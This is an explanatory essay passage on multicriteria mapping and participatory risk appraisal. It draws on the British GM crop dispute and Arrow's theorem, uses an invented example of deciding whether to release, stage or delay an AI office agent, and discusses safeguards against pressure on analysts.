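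*A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) describes a trial of the method during Britain's dispute over genetically modified (GM) food. The trial compared GM oilseed rape with other ways of growing the crop. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* reports that the researchers interviewed 12 leading figures from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations. A strategy director at the food company Unilever helped run the trial, and the team presented its results to the senior minister responsible.

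The most revealing disagreement was among the government's scientific advisers, whose committees usually emphasised what members agreed on. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* reports that individual members had radically different views about which issues to include, how to describe them and which mattered most. A minister who saw only a committee's joint advice could have mistaken a compromise between different ways of framing the problem for a scientific consensus.

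Twelve prominent people can't represent the public, and the interviews don't show how common each view was. Stirling and Mayer also advocated the method, and Mayer directed GeneWatch, a group that campaigned on genetic technology. Their finding is still useful because it depends only on a few advisers disagreeing.

Field trials helped with the factual part of the dispute over GM crops. British results published in 2003 showed that growing GM oilseed rape and beet was worse for wildlife than growing conventional varieties, while growing GM maize was better. All three GM crops tolerated weedkiller, which changed how farmers managed their fields. Some scientists therefore argued that the trials should have compared them with conventionally bred plants that also tolerated weedkiller. That comparison would isolate the effect of genetic modification, whereas the trials showed what might happen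 to wildlife if farmers switched to GM crops. Both questions are scientific, but a regulator has to choose which one matters for the decision.

Mapping can also reveal agreement. In the London borough of Camden, four panels of 12 residents and a parallel group of experts compared ways to address a shortage of kidneys for transplant. Some policies ranked clearly above others despite wide uncertainty. In a 2012 study of climate policy, specialists and members of the public consistently rated proposals to engineer the climate below cutting emissions. An assessment limited to the engineering proposals could not have produced that result.

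### Release, stage or delay?

An invented case shows how mapping might work for AI. A developer has built an agent that can do most of a company's office work. It could release the agent now, release it to a few customers at a time, or delay it for another year of tests. Engineers, a union and future users agree on how well each option would do, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Option | Safety | Jobs | Public control | Usefulness |
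|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Staged release | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Delay | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The groups disagree about how much each criterion matters. A group's total for an option is the sum of the option's scores, each multiplied by the weight the group gives that criterion. For the engineers, releasing now gets (0.5 × 4) + (0.1 × 3) + (0.1 × 2) + (0.3 × 9) = 5.2.

| Group | Weights: safety, jobs, control, usefulness | Release now | Staged release | Delay |
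|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 5.2 | 6.3 | **6.4** |
| Union | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | **6.6** |
| Users | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | **6.7** | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Average | | 5.1 | **5.9** | 5.8 |

Two of the three groups prefer delay, but staged release has the highest average. This is because the engineers only slightly prefer delay to staged release, while the users strongly dislike delay. Unlike a vote, an average takes that difference in strength into account. Other reasonable rules for combining the groups' preferences give other results.

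| Rule | Winner | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per group | Delay | Each group deserves an equal say, however many people it has |
| Highest average | Staged release | A point means the same to every group |
| Best result for the least satisfied group | Staged release | Avoiding a very bad result for anyone matters most |
| One vote per person, if users are 80 percent of the people | Release now | A large group may outvote a small one that has more to lose |

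With the same scores and weights, any of the three options can win depending on the rule, so whoever chooses the rule after seeing the totals can choose the winner. Even the average depends on a judgement about whose points count for more. If a point matters twice as much to union members because their livelihoods are at stake, counting their totals twice puts delay ahead by 6.0 to 5.8.

In real AI evaluations too, the handling of neutral answers can change the result. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) asked Montréal residents to compare street scenes from two versions of an image generator, one of them adjusted to fit local people's preferences. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Support for the adjusted version is therefore 70 percent without the neutral answers and 33 percent with them. Mushkani recommends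 treating the neutral answers as information for the city to act on, not as noise.

A map can show which disagreements better evidence might settle. Suppose the safety score for staged release could be anywhere from 5 to 8. The engineers' total for it would range from 5.3 to 6.8, so a good trial could move them from delay to staged release. The union's total would range only from 5.1 to 5.7, below its 6.6 for delay. More safety tests would not change the union's preference, because its main objection concerns jobs and control.

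A new option might bring the groups closer to agreement. Suppose the developer's customers agree to a staged release with guaranteed jobs for current staff, which scores 7 for safety, 8 for jobs, 6 for control and 6 for usefulness. Its totals are 6.7 for the engineers, 7.0 for the union and 6.4 for the users. The engineers and the union now rank it first, it has the highest average, and all three groups prefer it to the ordinary staged release. But the guarantee would cost employers money, and none of the four criteria includes that cost, so employers would want to add one that does.

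### What Arrow's theorem proves

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the difficulty of combining rankings is a general one. He considered rules that turn each person's ranking of three or more options into a ranking for the group. A good rule should arguably meet four conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings and always produces a consistent group ranking.
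- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the engineers still prefer delay, then staged release, then immediate release. The union now prefers staged release, then immediate release, then delay, and the users prefer immediate release, then delay, then staged release. Two groups prefer delay to staged release, two prefer staged to immediate release, and two prefer immediate release to delay, so each option loses to another.

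The original example has no such circle. Majorities prefer delay to staged release and staged release to immediate release, so voting gives a clear order. Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works perfectly in every possible case, but some cases can still be solved. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the average, which uses scores as well as rankings. The average avoids Arrow's result by assuming that different groups' points are comparable, and that assumption has to be justified separately.

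Stirling and colleagues cite Arrow to argue that analysis alone can't find a uniquely best solution for people who disagree about values. The theorem supports them to the extent that people must choose a rule for combining their rankings and accept its drawbacks. But it doesn't mean that all options are equally good, since every group in the example would be better off with the job guarantee than with the ordinary staged release. It also doesn't favour the public over experts, because a committee of engineers with different rankings faces the same problem.

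### Which tasks should stay technical?

People with the necessary training and access should remain responsible for measuring how well safeguards work and estimating how often they would fail in use. Affected people can still improve the estimates, as the Cumbrian farmers could have improved the sheep trial.

| Question | Who should lead | What others can add |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms and options should the assessment cover? | Officials and affected people | Specialists know of hazards that others have never met |
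| How often will the safeguard fail? | Specialists | Users and staff know the conditions in which it has to work |
| How many jobs will employers cut? | Economists | Workers know which tasks the forecast has missed |
| How much does each kind of harm matter? | The public, including those at risk | Specialists can describe what each harm does to people |
| How much risk is acceptable, and which rule combines conflicting views? | An accountable public authority, after deliberation | Specialists can say which limits they are able to check |
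| Did the predictions come true? | Specialists | Affected people can report harms that nobody was measuring |

The fourth question includes how to weigh different harms, such as how many lost jobs count as much as one death. The National Academies give a harder example, a choice between one person facing a 30 percent lifetime risk of cancer and two people facing 15 percent each. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 either way, so the estimate can't show whether spreading the risk is better.

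Some value choices are hidden inside technical work. In a standard statistical test, specialists start by assuming that an activity has no effect and drop that assumption only if there is strong evidence against it. A small study can therefore miss a real harm, and the National Academies note that this puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Specialists should still run the test, but explain how large a harm it could have missed and let others judge whether that is good enough.

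Stirling and colleagues think that asking people whether a risk is acceptable means little unless those people helped set the criteria at the start and the assessment gave the alternatives equal attention. A developer that asks the union to approve a finished safety report would meet neither condition.

### Pressure on the numbers

The main objection to joining the two kinds of work is that people who dislike a result may pressure the analysts to change it. In the release example, raising the safety score of staged release from 7 to 7.25 would change the engineers' first choice, and therefore the majority's preference between staged release and delay. A manager who wanted that result could ask for the extra quarter-point as a matter of "judgement", and few outsiders would notice.

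Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, argues that officials can't be sure a rule does what they intend unless they can see where the science ends and the value judgements begin. The National Academies partly agree. They criticise a rigid separation between risk assessment and risk management, but say the distinction helps to protect science from political pressure. The two positions are compatible if people can discuss what analysts should estimate without negotiating the results.

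Several safeguards would help to keep that line clear:

- Choose assumptions in advance. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) explains that the Red Book wanted agencies to adopt a written risk assessment policy for choosing among scientifically plausible assumptions. Individual assessors and managers could not then pick whichever one suited them, and exceptions would need a scientific reason.
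- Answer criticism in public. A 1994 study by the National Research Council wanted the EPA to invite comments on its methods and to respond to them.
- Choose technical advisers jointly. The National Academies report that this has sometimes reduced the number of disputes in which each side hires its own expert.
- Check the predictions. Stirling and colleagues want assessors to compare their estimates with what later happens, which would expose an analyst who repeatedly shaded the numbers.

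Before testing the AI agent, the developer could publish the scoring rules, the weights and the method of combining scores. Anyone who later changed a score would have to record the old figure, the new one and the evidence for the change. The developer could still choose convenient rules at the outset, so someone outside the company should approve them.

Isolating the analysts doesn't remove the pressure either. A company that controls which harms they study can get a reassuring result without changing any numbers. Openly discussing which harms to study makes this harder, but it also lets people who gain from delay keep asking for more analysis. A deadline and a provisional decision, like the one the water negotiators proposed, would limit this tactic.

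Provisional decisions can become hard to reverse. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials postponed the definitive risk analysis of a hazardous waste incinerator until after test burns. Neighbours feared that by then the owners would have invested so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the tests showed. A staged release of an AI agent could create the same problem once customers had dismissed staff and come to depend on the agent. Before the first stage, the developer and the regulator would need to agree which results would stop the second and how customers would manage without the agent.
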